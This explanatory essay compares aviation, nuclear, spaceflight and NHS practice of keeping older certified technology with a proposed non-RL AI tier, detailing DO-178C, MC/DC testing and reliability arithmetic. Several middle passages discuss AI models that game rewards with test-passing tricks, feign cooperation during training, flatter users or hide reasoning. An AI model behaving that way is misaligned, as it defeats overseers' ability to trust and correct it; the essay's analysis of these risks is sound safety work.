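# Safety-critical sectors that keep older, certified technology, and whether a slower AI tier trained without reinforcement learning could do the same

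## Older technology by choice, and the proposal for a slower AI tier

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) gave the Perseverance rover, which has worked on Mars since February 2021, two identical main computers. Each uses a radiation-hardened version of the PowerPC 750, a desktop-computer chip from the late 1990s. The main computers monitor the rover's temperature and power and schedule its contact with Earth, according to NASA's *Rover Components*. The rover also carries a commercial processor of the kind used in many mid-2010s smartphones, which JPL installed to relay messages to Ingenuity, a small experimental helicopter. This processor runs more than 100 times faster than the main computers, according to NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Now Autonomously Pinpoints Its Location on Mars* (2026).

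Aviation, nuclear power and medicine, like spaceflight, rely on equipment years behind the best available, often because the older version comes with *assurance*. Assurance is justified confidence, backed by evidence that others can inspect, that a system will not cause a stated harm. *Certification* is a regulator's formal acceptance of that evidence, and nobody may use the product without it. Users give up performance in return. The *capability lag* is the gap between the technology in use and the best available, measured in years or in performance.

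Some AI safety researchers want to hold back part of AI in a roughly comparable way. They favour models trained only to predict text, or adjusted only lightly afterwards, over models trained by rewarding results. Such models could form a separate tier for research, forecasting and high-stakes advice, and stay in service while more capable models do other work. The tier would be slower in that its abilities would improve more slowly, though it might well answer questions just as fast.

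### What is old, and what it does

Some aircraft have relied on floppy disks to load navigation data. When British Airways retired its Boeing 747-400s in 2020, a security firm toured one and found 3.5-inch disks used to update the navigation database, according to Fox Business' *Boeing 747s receiving key updates through floppy disks, report says*. An engineer had to bring a new set to the aircraft every 28 days. GE Aerospace's *Navigation Database Services* gives troubleshooting advice to customers who still use diskettes, "an aging medium" that can cause loading errors.

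Perseverance's processor is typical for a spacecraft. The New Horizons probe left for Pluto in 2006 with a radiation-hardened version of the chip in the original PlayStation, a mid-1990s games console. Engadget attributes both choices of processor to NASA's preference for technology that has already proved reliable.

Nuclear plants use instrumentation and control systems to measure conditions such as reactor pressure and temperature and to trigger protective action when a reading goes out of bounds. Much of the American fleet still relies on analog controls, which represent measurements as continuously varying electrical signals and use no software, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2026). In January 2026 the NRC allowed the Limerick plant in Pennsylvania to replace several analog safety systems with a single digital one, the largest digital retrofit yet approved for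 an operating American plant. Limerick's two reactors date from 1986 and 1990, and the modernization project costs $167 million, according to World Nuclear News' *US NRC approves Limerick digital retrofit project*.

Hospitals keep old software inside expensive machines. Some MRI scanners in England's health service (NHS) contained Windows XP, an operating system from 2001, long after Microsoft stopped issuing routine security fixes for it. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), an inquiry by the UK's public spending watchdog into a cyber attack on the NHS, found that about 5% of all NHS computers and medical equipment still ran XP in May 2017.

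### Three kinds of lag

It matters whether an old product, such as a chip or a computer, was chosen for its track record or just never updated.

**Choosing older technology for its record.** Perseverance carries a fast commercial chip, but JPL left the rover's vital functions to slower chips of an older design. Nobody can repair a computer on Mars, and the commercial chip was unproven in space. The older design had a *service record*, meaning the accumulated hours or uses of a product in real operation, including its failures (spaceflight engineers call this "heritage"). JPL could risk using the commercial chip in the Ingenuity helicopter because Ingenuity's purpose was to test what was possible. It flew 72 times, though JPL had expected at most five flights. After that experience, the team began in 2026 to use the fast chip to work out the rover's position. This kind of lag can therefore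 shrink as the newer product builds up its own service record.

**Lag as a by-product of costly approval.** Older products can stay in use even when nobody prefers them, because getting better ones approved costs too much. The U.S. Congress, in the *Small Airplane Revitalization Act of 2013*, found that the average small airplane in the United States was 40 years old and blamed regulatory barriers for the lack of new designs. Congress also thought the barriers hurt safety by making it harder to fit new safety equipment to old aircraft. It ordered the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to replace detailed design prescriptions with performance requirements. Idaho National Laboratory's *Safety Related Instrumentation Control Pilot Upgrade* (2024) similarly attributes the age of nuclear controls largely to regulatory barriers that the industry and the NRC have since mostly removed.

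**Plain neglect** left NHS computers open to attack in 2017. Microsoft released a fix for a flaw in Windows that March. On 17 March and again on 28 April, the NHS's technology agency told hospitals to install it. On 12 May the WannaCry ransomware, a program that locks computers and demands payment, spread through that flaw. Most of the infected NHS machines ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, but their owners had not installed the fix. The attack disrupted at least 80 of 236 NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services, and the NHS estimated that it led to about 19,000 cancelled appointments. The MRI scanners are a less clear case of neglect, because hospitals needed the manufacturers' help to update them, and the National Audit Office described that support as often poor.

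Air traffic control in the United States also has systems that nobody would choose today. After an old system failed and shut down the national airspace in 2023, the FAA rated 51 of its 138 systems unsustainable. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reported in *Air Traffic Control* (2025) that the planned replacements for the systems that worried it most were at least six to ten years from completion.

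An argument for a slower AI tier can draw only on cases where people chose older technology because of the evidence behind it. In small airplanes, an old product can be less safe than the one the rules keep out, and WannaCry is not a precedent to follow.

### How developers train a model

A large language model starts with *pretraining*. Developers give it an enormous body of text, broken into *tokens* (words or fragments of words), and have it predict each token from those before it. After each guess, they adjust the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token more probable. To predict text about chemistry or law well, the model has to learn a good deal about both. Until about 2023, most progress came from larger-scale pretraining. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025)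 puts the growth in pretraining between OpenAI's GPT-1 and GPT-4 at a factor of a million.

*Outcome-based reinforcement learning* (RL) usually comes later. The model attempts a task, such as a mathematics or programming problem, often writing thousands of tokens of reasoning, and a checker scores the result. Training then makes whatever the model did on successful attempts more likely. Models can learn forecasting the same way. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes models that received true-or-false questions about events, along with news articles from before the forecast date, and learned from the actual outcomes.

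Pretraining gives a model far more information per token than reinforcement learning does. By the Oxford estimate, each token late in pretraining teaches the model perhaps three bits. In reinforcement learning, a pass-or-fail score gives at most one bit for a whole attempt, which may run to 10,000 tokens, or a million on long tasks. The score also doesn't specify how the model should reach the result, which is the source of much of the safety concern.

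*Light tuning* sits between them. A model fresh from pretraining continues whatever text it receives, so a question may produce a list of further questions. Developers therefore train it on examples of helpful answers, and often on human ratings of its replies, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF is a form of reinforcement learning, but *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, a forum essay from late 2024, separates it from training "intended to make models more capable", on the grounds that RLHF mostly teaches a model to use abilities it already has. Following this distinction, the *non-RL tier* here means models kept in service that are pretrained or lightly tuned and have had no outcome-based reinforcement learning.

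Some people dispute that light tuning is harmless. One reader of the essay asked why rewarding correct solutions should teach a model to plan ahead if rewarding pleasing replies does not. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, a research organisation whose scientific work is led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, traces sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) to training that aims to please, because it teaches a model to attend to the effects of its own words. On that view, only a pure predictor would qualify for the slower tier.

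The last term is *agentic*, which describes a system that pursues goals through chains of actions rather than answering or predicting. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) divides agency into three components, each a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A scale can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send email. Goal-directedness is a preference for some outcomes over others, as a chess engine prefers winning. Intelligence is the ability to learn and reason. According to the paper, a model that only learns the patterns of human text has no goal as a predictor. It can easily acquire one through tuning, reinforcement learning, or just the software around it, because people pursue goals and a model that imitates their writing will imitate that too.

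### Why keep such models, and why they would fall behind

The late-2024 essay contains the simplest version of the argument. A model that learns to imitate human writing is under little pressure to exceed human ability and has no training in long-range planning. If it reasons step by step, it does so in language that people can read. A model rewarded for final results may instead find superhuman strategies, and its written reasoning may gradually stop reflecting how it reaches its answers, because only the answers earn the reward.

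A second worry is that models with different motives can earn the same reward. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety*, a 2026 forum post, gives the example of a programming task where a sound solution and a brittle trick that only passes the tests get the same score. By the same logic, the training process cannot distinguish a cooperative model from one that only acts cooperative during training. The post treats instruction-tuned models as broadly acceptable and sees the greatest risk in the outcome-based phase of training, where models also become most capable.

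Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a non-agentic "Scientist AI" that would help human scientists, check the proposed actions of AI agents for danger, and assist with research on more advanced AI. They do not think ordinary pretraining is enough, since a model can learn deception by imitating people. LawZero's design therefore rewrites the training data to present claims as things particular sources wrote, so the model has to infer whether they are true. It also removes any training signal about the effects of the model's predictions on the world. A lightly tuned chatbot and LawZero's predictor would both fit in a non-RL tier, but the case for each is different.

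The sharpest disagreement in the discussion under the 2024 essay is over which models to compare. One critic granted that adding reinforcement learning to a given model makes it riskier. But for any fixed level of ability, the critic would rather reach it with a weaker text predictor that reasons at length in words than with a stronger one that does more of its thinking internally, where nobody can read it. The essay's author rejected this comparison, arguing that the first priority should be to stay below a dangerous level of ability. The critic's comparison makes more sense to someone who expects AI to reach that level regardless than to someone who thinks restraint is possible.

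Almost nobody in this debate expects models without outcome-based training to keep up with the leading ones. By late 2025 the growth of pretraining had slowed, and the large gains in mathematics and software engineering came from reinforcement learning on top of it. Forecasting, one of the tasks meant for the slower tier, has benefited too. In *Do Your Own Research* (2026), a model learned through outcome-based training when to search for information, and became more accurate while searching less. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Yoshua Bengio described a predictor trained without reinforcement learning as the foundation of a safe system. The episode's announcement, *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, cites critics who object that the leading models advance so fast, and cost so much to match, that his alternative may arrive too late to matter.

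### The argument by analogy

Safety-critical industries still use older equipment even though it lags behind newer technology. The argument for the slower AI tier is that slower models could stay in use in the same way, and it depends on five premises.

1. **The older product carries safety evidence that the newer one lacks.** Perseverance's main processors had a record in space. For AI, the evidence would have to concern models without outcome-based training specifically, and outsiders would have to be able to inspect it. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, offer a safety case for a predictor of this type.
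2. **It does the job well enough.** A slow chip can manage a rover's power supply. A slower model would have to give research help, forecasts and advice good enough that using it does not itself cause harm through missed answers.
3. **Its surroundings change slowly enough for the evidence to stay valid.** A reactor's physics is the same as when engineers tested its controls. A language model's surroundings include its users, the software that connects to it, attackers, and the events about which people ask it.
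4. **It can still be made and maintained at a bearable price.** The threat here is *obsolescence*, the state in which a product still works but its parts, suppliers or skilled staff are disappearing. A model also needs hardware to run on and, if its knowledge is to stay current, new training.
5. **Something stops users and rivals from switching.** An airline may not install whatever flight computer it likes. For AI, one reader of the 2024 essay put the difficulty plainly: "People want a system that actually does their work".

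The argument depends on all five premises together. A model with excellent safety evidence would be safe but unused if nothing kept its users from leaving. If a rule kept users on an older model without such evidence, they would have all the disadvantages of older technology and be no safer.

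## How aircraft software is approved and why changing it is costly

Airliners rely on software for functions such as flight control, fuel management and navigation, but the FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certify only complete aircraft and engines, not individual programs. They do this because experience has shown that many dangerous situations come from unexpected interactions between systems that their designers thought were separate, according to John Rushby (2011) in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*. The evidence for any one program therefore starts with the aircraft it is part of.

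### From a hazard to a number

Engineers first list what each system does and how it could fail. It may stop working, work incorrectly, or do something nobody intended, and the last two are often worse than the first. They then change the design to remove or reduce the danger, but each change can add new hazards. In Rushby's example, an automatic extinguishing system helps protect against fire in the cargo hold, but engineers must then ask what happens if that system fails and what new hazards it adds.

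Next they rank every possible failure by the severity of its effect. The FAA's guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), defines five levels of severity, and the worse the effect, the rarer the failure must be. Severity also determines how rigorously developers must build any software that could cause the failure, as the last two columns show.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest acceptable rate, per flight hour | Software level | Objectives in DO-178C |
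|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | About 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |
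| No safety effect | Inconvenience, such as a dead entertainment screen | No limit | E | None |

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from arithmetic about a fleet. Rushby supposes 100 aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10 million hours in all. Each aircraft has ten systems, and each system can fail catastrophically in ten ways, which makes 100 possible failures. For the fleet to have no more than about one catastrophe in those 10 million hours, each of the 100 failures must happen no more than about once in a billion hours.

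British regulators reached the same number by a different method in the 1960s, when they certified Concorde. Severe accidents were then happening about once per million flight hours, and the regulators attributed a tenth of them to aircraft systems. They therefore allowed one severe accident per 10 million hours from all system failures combined. Adding up every hazard on the aircraft proved impractical, so they assumed there were no more than 100 catastrophic ones and divided by 100, which gave a limit of one in a billion hours for each.

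Today's fleets are much larger than the one in Rushby's example. A thousand aircraft on the same schedule would fly 100 million hours, and if each of the 100 possible failures occurred at the permitted rate, the fleet would suffer about ten catastrophes. Real aircraft do far better. The FAA has kept the figure because aircraft designed with it have proved acceptably safe, but it treats the number as an aid to judgment. A calculation that meets the target counts for little if experience shows that the failure can happen. The agency also requires that no single failure be able to cause a catastrophe, however low its calculated probability.

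### From the number to a list of tasks

Engineers can estimate how often a pump will fail from the record of similar pumps. Software doesn't wear out, and a bug causes the same failure whenever the program meets the same circumstances, so the only uncertainty is how often those circumstances arise. Nobody can run a program for a billion hours before approving it, and the FAA accepts that testing every possible state of a complex system is impossible or impractical. It therefore relies on *development assurance*, evidence of how carefully people specified, built and checked the software.

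The main standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, which the American industry body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE published in December 2011. It sets *objectives*, such as documenting the requirements or testing to a certain thoroughness, and developers may choose how to meet them. Software that could cause a catastrophe belongs to Level A and must meet all 71 objectives, while Level D software must meet 26. The 1992 edition, DO-178B, had 66 objectives for Level A, 65 for B, 57 for C and 28 for D. Levels A and B have almost the same number of objectives, but Level A developers must have more of the work done *with independence*, meaning by people outside the team that wrote the software.

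Much of the labour goes into *traceability*. Engineers write high-level requirements, which describe what the software must do as seen from the rest of the aircraft. They refine these into low-level requirements detailed enough to program from, then link each requirement to the code that carries it out and the tests that check it. In *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment* (Wong, 2014), Romanski, who heads a company that does this work, says his staff often find that one high-level requirement leads to several low-level ones, or the reverse. Auditors kept asking about such links, so the company now writes an explanation for each one that isn't obvious and controls these explanations as strictly as the requirements.

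Auditors usually visit at planning, during development, during verification and at the end. Many work for the manufacturer as *designated engineering representatives*, whom the FAA approves to do much of its checking. This looks like a conflict of interest. Rushby reports the defence that insiders know their system better than a visitor could and that the arrangement provides far more people to do the checking. Rushby's own concern is that manufacturers have outsourced software to firms without a safety tradition, where the representative is an outside consultant.

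### Testing one decision thoroughly

Level A developers must also show that their tests exercise the program's logic, by a criterion named *modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC). Suppose that a cabin door may unlock if the aircraft is on the ground (A) and the pressure inside equals the pressure outside (B), or if the crew pull an emergency handle (C). The program evaluates "(A and B) or C". Three conditions, each true or false, make eight combinations, and an exhaustive test would try them all. For MC/DC, each condition needs only a pair of tests in which that condition alone changes and the result changes with it. Four tests are enough:

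| Test | A: on the ground | B: pressure equal | C: handle pulled | Door unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | yes |
| 2 | false | true | false | no |
| 3 | true | false | false | no |
| 4 | true | false | true | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, tests 1 and 3 only in B, and tests 3 and 4 only in C. If the programmer had typed "A or B" by mistake, test 2 would unlock the door in flight and expose the error. The number of tests avoided grows quickly with the number of conditions. A decision with 20 independent conditions needs as few as 21 tests, while testing every combination would take 1,048,576.

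Engineers must write these tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code the tests exercise. Software can generate tests from the code itself, but Romanski objects that such tests check only what the code does, not what it should do. If tests for every requirement leave some code untouched, then a requirement is missing, a test is missing, or the code serves no purpose. Developers must also look for *dead code*, which the program can never reach, because supposedly unreachable code has sometimes turned out to be reachable in situations not anticipated in the requirements.

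MC/DC cannot reveal that a requirement is wrong. If the door should also have stayed locked while the engines were running, all four tests would still pass. According to Rushby, incident reports trace essentially every failure of flight software to faulty requirements and none to programming errors. *Explaining Software Certification*, a later set of his slides, describes an Airbus A340 that lost two engines near the end of a flight from Hong Kong to London in 2005, with some of its fuel tanks critically low. The healthier of its two fuel computers was supposed to be in control, but both had faults. As its requirements specified, the software selected the computer that could no longer send commands, and it did not switch to the backups because the two computers had not both signaled failure.

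### Why a small change reopens the evidence

To change one number in Level A software, such as the fuel level at which a pump starts, one person must revise the requirement and another must review it. The team then updates the links, rewrites the affected tests, rebuilds the program and tests it again. Romanski's company tests the complete program exactly as it will run in the aircraft, on the principle that "what flies is what is tested", so a program with one changed number no longer counts as tested. The links save work by showing which requirements and tests the change affects, so the team can leave the others alone.

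The next step is aircraft-level evidence. For any modification, the FAA requires at least an assessment of how it affects the existing safety analysis. The assessment may lead to a short statement that the old analysis still holds, or to a new plan for demonstrating compliance. If a company other than the original manufacturer wants to modify the aircraft and the manufacturer won't share its data, that company may have to recreate the analysis for every part the change affects.

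There are no good public figures for the cost of approving aircraft software and changes to it. Rushby notes that companies keep their internal data private, and says only that DO-178B removes programming defects "at great cost". For the capability lag, the total cost matters less than the fact that much of it is fixed, since planning, audits and a new round of testing cost nearly as much for a small change as for a larger one.

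If, for example, reapproval cost $1 million for any change, a company would turn down an improvement worth $900,000. If it kept turning down similar improvements, after ten years its product might be ten improvements behind, even though nobody had ever preferred the old version. Companies can save up changes and certify them together, but this delays finished improvements until the others are ready.

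Delays in approving aircraft software can lead to deaths. Rushby attributes the most important recent gain in aircraft safety to a warning system that depends on software. It alerts disoriented pilots who are about to fly a working aircraft into the ground. These accidents used to cause half of all aviation deaths. An approval process that delayed such a system by a year would have to prevent many software failures to make up for the additional deaths.

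Newer aircraft designs make software harder to change in one respect. An autopilot used to have its own computers, which limited how far a fault could spread. Many functions now share one computer and one network, and engineers have to show that each function works both alone and alongside the others on the fully loaded machine. A change to one program can therefore raise doubts about whether the others still work correctly.

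### Multicore processors

A *multicore processor* is a chip with several processing units, or cores, that run programs at the same time. Dual-core chips for desktop computers went on sale in 2005. Collins Aerospace says its cockpit display, approved in September 2024, was the first equipment the FAA approved with every core of a multicore chip in use. The display offers 75% more capability than a traditional single-core processor, according to ASDNews' *Collins Aerospace Receives First-Ever FAA Approval to Increase Cockpit Processing Power* (2024).

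Part of that delay of nearly twenty years reflects a technical problem that engineers call *interference*. Cores on one chip usually share memory and the internal connections to it, so when two cores need the same resource at once, one has to wait. A program that meets its deadline when it runs alone may therefore miss it when an unrelated program is running on another core, even if the two exchange no data.

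Flight software has strict deadlines, so developers must know each task's *worst-case execution time*, the longest it can ever take. On a single core, they can analyse the task and whatever interrupts it. On several cores, the time also depends on what the other cores might be doing. The manufacturer may not disclose how the chip controls its internal traffic, so a simulation may not match the real chip.

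The FAA's *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024) advises applicants to identify every channel through which programs could interfere with one another, reduce the interference, and verify that the remedy works. They should also confirm that the programs never need more of the chip's resources than it can supply. One way to reduce interference is *robust partitioning*, which guarantees each program its own share of memory and time regardless of what the others do. Applicants should run their tests on the actual chip in its final configuration. If they later switch on another core, they have to consider the guidance again.

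This guidance does not cover some ordinary features of modern chips. The FAA left out simultaneous multithreading, in which one core handles several streams of instructions at once, because neither the industry nor the regulators know enough about it yet. The guidance also does not cover operating systems that move programs between cores as they run. An applicant who wants to use these features must make a separate case.

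The rest of the delay was administrative. Regulators from several countries published a joint position paper on multicore chips in 2016, and EASA handled individual projects through special review items. *EASA and FAA to issue further guidance on multicore certification this year* (Aviation Today, 2020) reported that, as of February 2020, EASA expected to issue formal guidance jointly with the FAA that year. EASA's version appeared in January 2022 and the FAA's in January 2024, with the same technical content. In the meantime, a company could seek approval for a multicore computer, but without settled rules it could not predict what evidence would be enough, so using a single core was the less risky business decision, regardless of its effect on safety.

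### The argument missing from the standard

Failure targets are rates, such as one failure in a billion hours, but the objectives of DO-178C all concern correctness, and higher levels add more of them. Rushby objects that the standard does not explain how more evidence of correctness leads to a lower failure rate, a question he says has received little attention.

An applicant may replace a prescribed method with another that serves the same intent, but the standard does not state the intent of most objectives. The apparent purpose of modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) is to ensure that code is tested thoroughly. It also uncovers dead code and forces engineers to write detailed requirements, since tests written from vague ones could not reach every branch of the code. A team that replaced MC/DC with a new testing method might still test thoroughly but lose the other two benefits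 without noticing.

Defenders of the standard can point to its safety record. According to *What is DO-178C?*, by AdaCore, a company that makes programming tools for such software, the committee that wrote DO-178C discussed requiring an explicit safety argument for each product. It decided to change as little as possible because DO-178B had worked. Rushby wrote in 2011 that no crash in passenger service had been blamed on a software error, though this was before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. However, the record doesn't show how much the standard itself contributed. Rushby thinks that experienced suppliers, close supervision by Boeing and Airbus, slow changes in design and thorough accident investigations may explain part of the success.

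Another reply is that written safety arguments can be bad. After a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, crashed in 2006, an independent review found its safety case worthless. A standard at least draws on the experience of a whole industry, which a company writing its own argument lacks.

Rushby tries to supply the missing argument, using an idea that he credits to earlier work by Bertolini and Strigini and by Littlewood. Call software *perfect* if it will never cause a safety failure, however long it runs. Nobody can be sure that a program is perfect, but more checking makes it more likely. The chance of a failure is then the product of two numbers:

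P(failure) = P(imperfect) × P(failure, if imperfect)

Aviation's checks aim to reduce the chance that software is imperfect. Rushby does not believe this chance is as low as one in a billion for Level A software, which is what the billion-hour target would imply if an imperfect program were bound to fail. In the later slides he assumes a chance of 1 in 100, which gives 99% confidence that the fleet will never suffer a catastrophic software failure. Flight tests and a small initial fleet provide some protection in the remaining 1% of cases. Ten aircraft flying for six months accumulate few hours, and their safe operation then helps justify expanding the fleet. This argument seems plausible, but nobody has measured the 1 in 100, and it works only if use expands gradually.

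### Would machine-written proofs make change cheaper?

*Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property for every possible input, whereas testing checks only some of them. A supplement to DO-178C, published with it in 2011, lets such proofs replace some of the required tests. The analysis must never miss an error of the kind it looks for, and the mathematical model must represent the software accurately. Few people could write the proofs, which took years.

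AI is changing that. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes proofs that its model Claude wrote about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic and its partner Theorem published the proofs in October 2026. The libraries already had *fuzz tests*, which feed a program large numbers of varied inputs to try to make it crash. The team converted these tests into formal statements, and Claude proved that no input up to 64 megabytes would cause a crash. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, or about 600,000 for a typical program, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Claude also found hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed and prepared fixes.

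Claude's own reliability matters less than one might expect. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that a small program checks every step of a proof and rejects invalid ones, so a model that writes nonsense has to try again. Rerunning the check after a change takes little effort, and an AI can repair the steps that no longer work. That would reduce the repeated work of reapproval.

Proofs about compiled code are especially attractive for aviation because a *compiler*, which translates what programmers write into instructions for the chip, can introduce errors. Aircraft developers seldom put their compilers through the demanding approval that would let them trust the output, which is one reason they test the final code so heavily. A proof about the final code doesn't depend on the compiler being correct. The Anthropic work concerned RISC-V, a relatively simple chip design. Later that month,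 *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reported a similar proof for one complete program on x86, the more complicated design found in most desktop computers.

However, Claude proved only a modest property. The proofs cover 239 specific test programs in a modelled environment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), and a program that never crashes can still pump fuel into the wrong tank. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove. Aviation has faced this problem for some time, because its programming errors are already rare and its remaining failures come from flawed requirements.

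Cheap proofs would therefore probably make aircraft software less expensive before they made it much safer. They would help most with changes that don't affect the requirements, such as moving an old program to a new chip or compiler. Engineers would still have to reassess the aircraft as a whole and show that the program meets its deadlines on the new chip, since a proof about crashes does not cover timing. Regulators would also have to agree on which tests the proofs replace, and for MC/DC they would again face the question of unwritten intent.

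### Machine learning in the cockpit

Machine learning makes the first step of this process difficult. Engineers can trace a line of conventional code to a requirement, but nobody writes requirements for the individual parameters of a neural network, because training sets millions of them together from data. EASA (2026), in a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, acknowledges that requirements may not fully describe how such a system behaves, and that a model cannot be judged apart from its data and training. An earlier joint report by EUROCAE and SAE International, which publishes the industry's hazard-analysis guidelines, concluded that traditional development assurance was not enough by itself.

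EASA has responded by asking for more evidence while keeping its safety expectations the same. Applicants would have to show how they chose and labelled their data, whether the data represent real operating conditions, and how the model handles unusual inputs. They would also have to monitor for declining performance in service. EASA sorts applications by how much the machine does. At Level 1 it assists a person, at Level 2 it acts under human oversight, and at Level 3 it may operate with little or no human intervention.

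EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for AI in November 2025. They concern Levels 1 and 2 and cover systems that learn from data, including supervised learning (from labelled examples) and unsupervised learning (from unlabelled data), according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply this general framework to particular parts of aviation. It published a new draft of its technical guidance in June 2026.

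Aviation regulators in Europe and the United States have begun with *frozen models*, whose parameters do not change after approval. EASA assumes in its guidance that models are trained before installation. In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety, the FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing and would need continual assurance. SAE and EUROCAE, which have worked on a joint standard (ARP6983/ED-324) since 2019, also started with supervised models that stay fixed in operation. Medical regulators prefer frozen models for similar reasons.

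Freezing a model ensures that the version in flight is the one engineers tested, but it makes each later improvement a change to an approved product. With ordinary software, a team can use the links between requirements, code and tests to show which parts a change left alone. Retraining a neural network can alter every parameter, so the team can't isolate the change this way and may have to repeat most of its tests. Changing a model could therefore cost even more than changing conventional code.

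EASA's work on AI began with supervised and unsupervised learning. It listed both reinforcement learning and large language models among the emerging technologies for discussion at its AI conference in September 2026. EASA's technical guidance covers AI built for specific jobs in defined conditions. A language model that answers questions on any subject does not fit that description, even if it is trained without reinforcement learning.

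## What a long record of safe service proves

JPL's choice of an older chip for Perseverance and the usual defence of DO-178C both rest on a service record. Simple arithmetic shows how much such a record can prove, provided that the product and its operating conditions stay the same.

### Three divided by the hours flown

Suppose that a program fails at a steady average rate of λ times per hour. The chance that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn), where e is about 2.718. The higher the rate, the less likely a long clean record becomes. Statisticians therefore look for the rate at which a clean record of n hours would occur only 5% of the time:

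e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and λ ≈ 3/n

If the true rate were higher than 3/n, fewer than one in twenty such programs would have run without a failure. Engineers therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) shows that the 3 becomes 4.6 for 99% confidence. The same rule applies to software that acts only on demand, such as a program that shuts down a reactor. After 3,000 demands without a failure, engineers can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000 demands.

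The fleet in Rushby's example flies about 10 million hours over its lifetime. If a program ran that long without failing, its owners could claim a failure rate below 3 per 10 million hours. Aviation's target for catastrophic failures is 300 times stricter, at 1 per billion hours. Supporting that claim would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 10,000 years of flying by the same fleet. *EASA Orders Immediate Airbus A320 Flight Control Software Changes* (Aviation Week, 2025) puts the A320 family at about 9,900 aircraft in service. Even that fleet would need about a century, at 3,000 hours per aircraft per year.

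The program may be much better than the record can show, and may never fail at all. But Rushby doubts that aircraft software meets the target in practice. Several incidents involved software that had flown far less than a billion hours, so he thinks the overall failure rate of recent aircraft software may be around 1 in 10 million hours, or worse.

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n. Fixing the fault doesn't restore the clean record, because the repaired program is a new version with no record yet.

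### Testing instead of waiting

The same arithmetic limits laboratory testing. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) calculates how long testers at NASA would have to run a flight computer before they could expect to see one failure. It assumes a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight, ten times stricter than the usual target of one in a billion per hour. The average time to a failure is then 10 billion hours, or about 1.14 million years. With 10,000 computers running at once, the test would take 114 years. At the usual hourly target, the same 10,000 computers would still need about 11 years, and Butler and Finelli thought budgets rarely allowed more than ten test units.

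They also considered a less direct method, in which testers find a bug, remove it, measure how often the program now fails, and repeat. If the failure rate falls along a smooth curve, the testers can extend the curve to predict how many bugs they must remove to reach the target. In one experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% over the first six measurements. The curve implied that the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, but the last would cause failures so rarely that finding it alone would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

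Testing does work for systems that seldom have to act. If a system receives one input a day and testers can simulate each input in a tenth of a second, they can simulate centuries of use and meet even Butler and Finelli's strict target in little more than a year. A flight control program receives ten or more inputs every second, so testers have little idle time to skip.

### What to expect next

In 1993, the software reliability specialists Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini considered someone who knows only that a program has run for t hours without failing, and who treated all failure rates as equally plausible before seeing that record. For that person, the probability that the program runs for another s hours without failing is t/(t + s).

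| Clean hours so far | Failure rate is below (95% confidence) | Chance of no failure in the next 10 million hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million hours | 9% |
| 10 million | 3 in 10 million hours | 50% |
| 100 million | 3 in 100 million hours | 91% |
| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion hours | 99.7% |

A program that has run for any length of time without failure has an even chance of running that long again without one. The record is much better evidence about the near future. After 10 million hours without failure, the chance of a failure on the next ten-hour flight is about one in a million. That justifies the next step in a gradual expansion, but it doesn't justify claiming on the first day of service that a large fleet will be safe for its entire life.

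### Adding what people know about the design

Engineers also have evidence from the software's development. The *probability of perfection*, which Rushby uses to make sense of aviation's checks, is a way to combine this evidence with the statistics.

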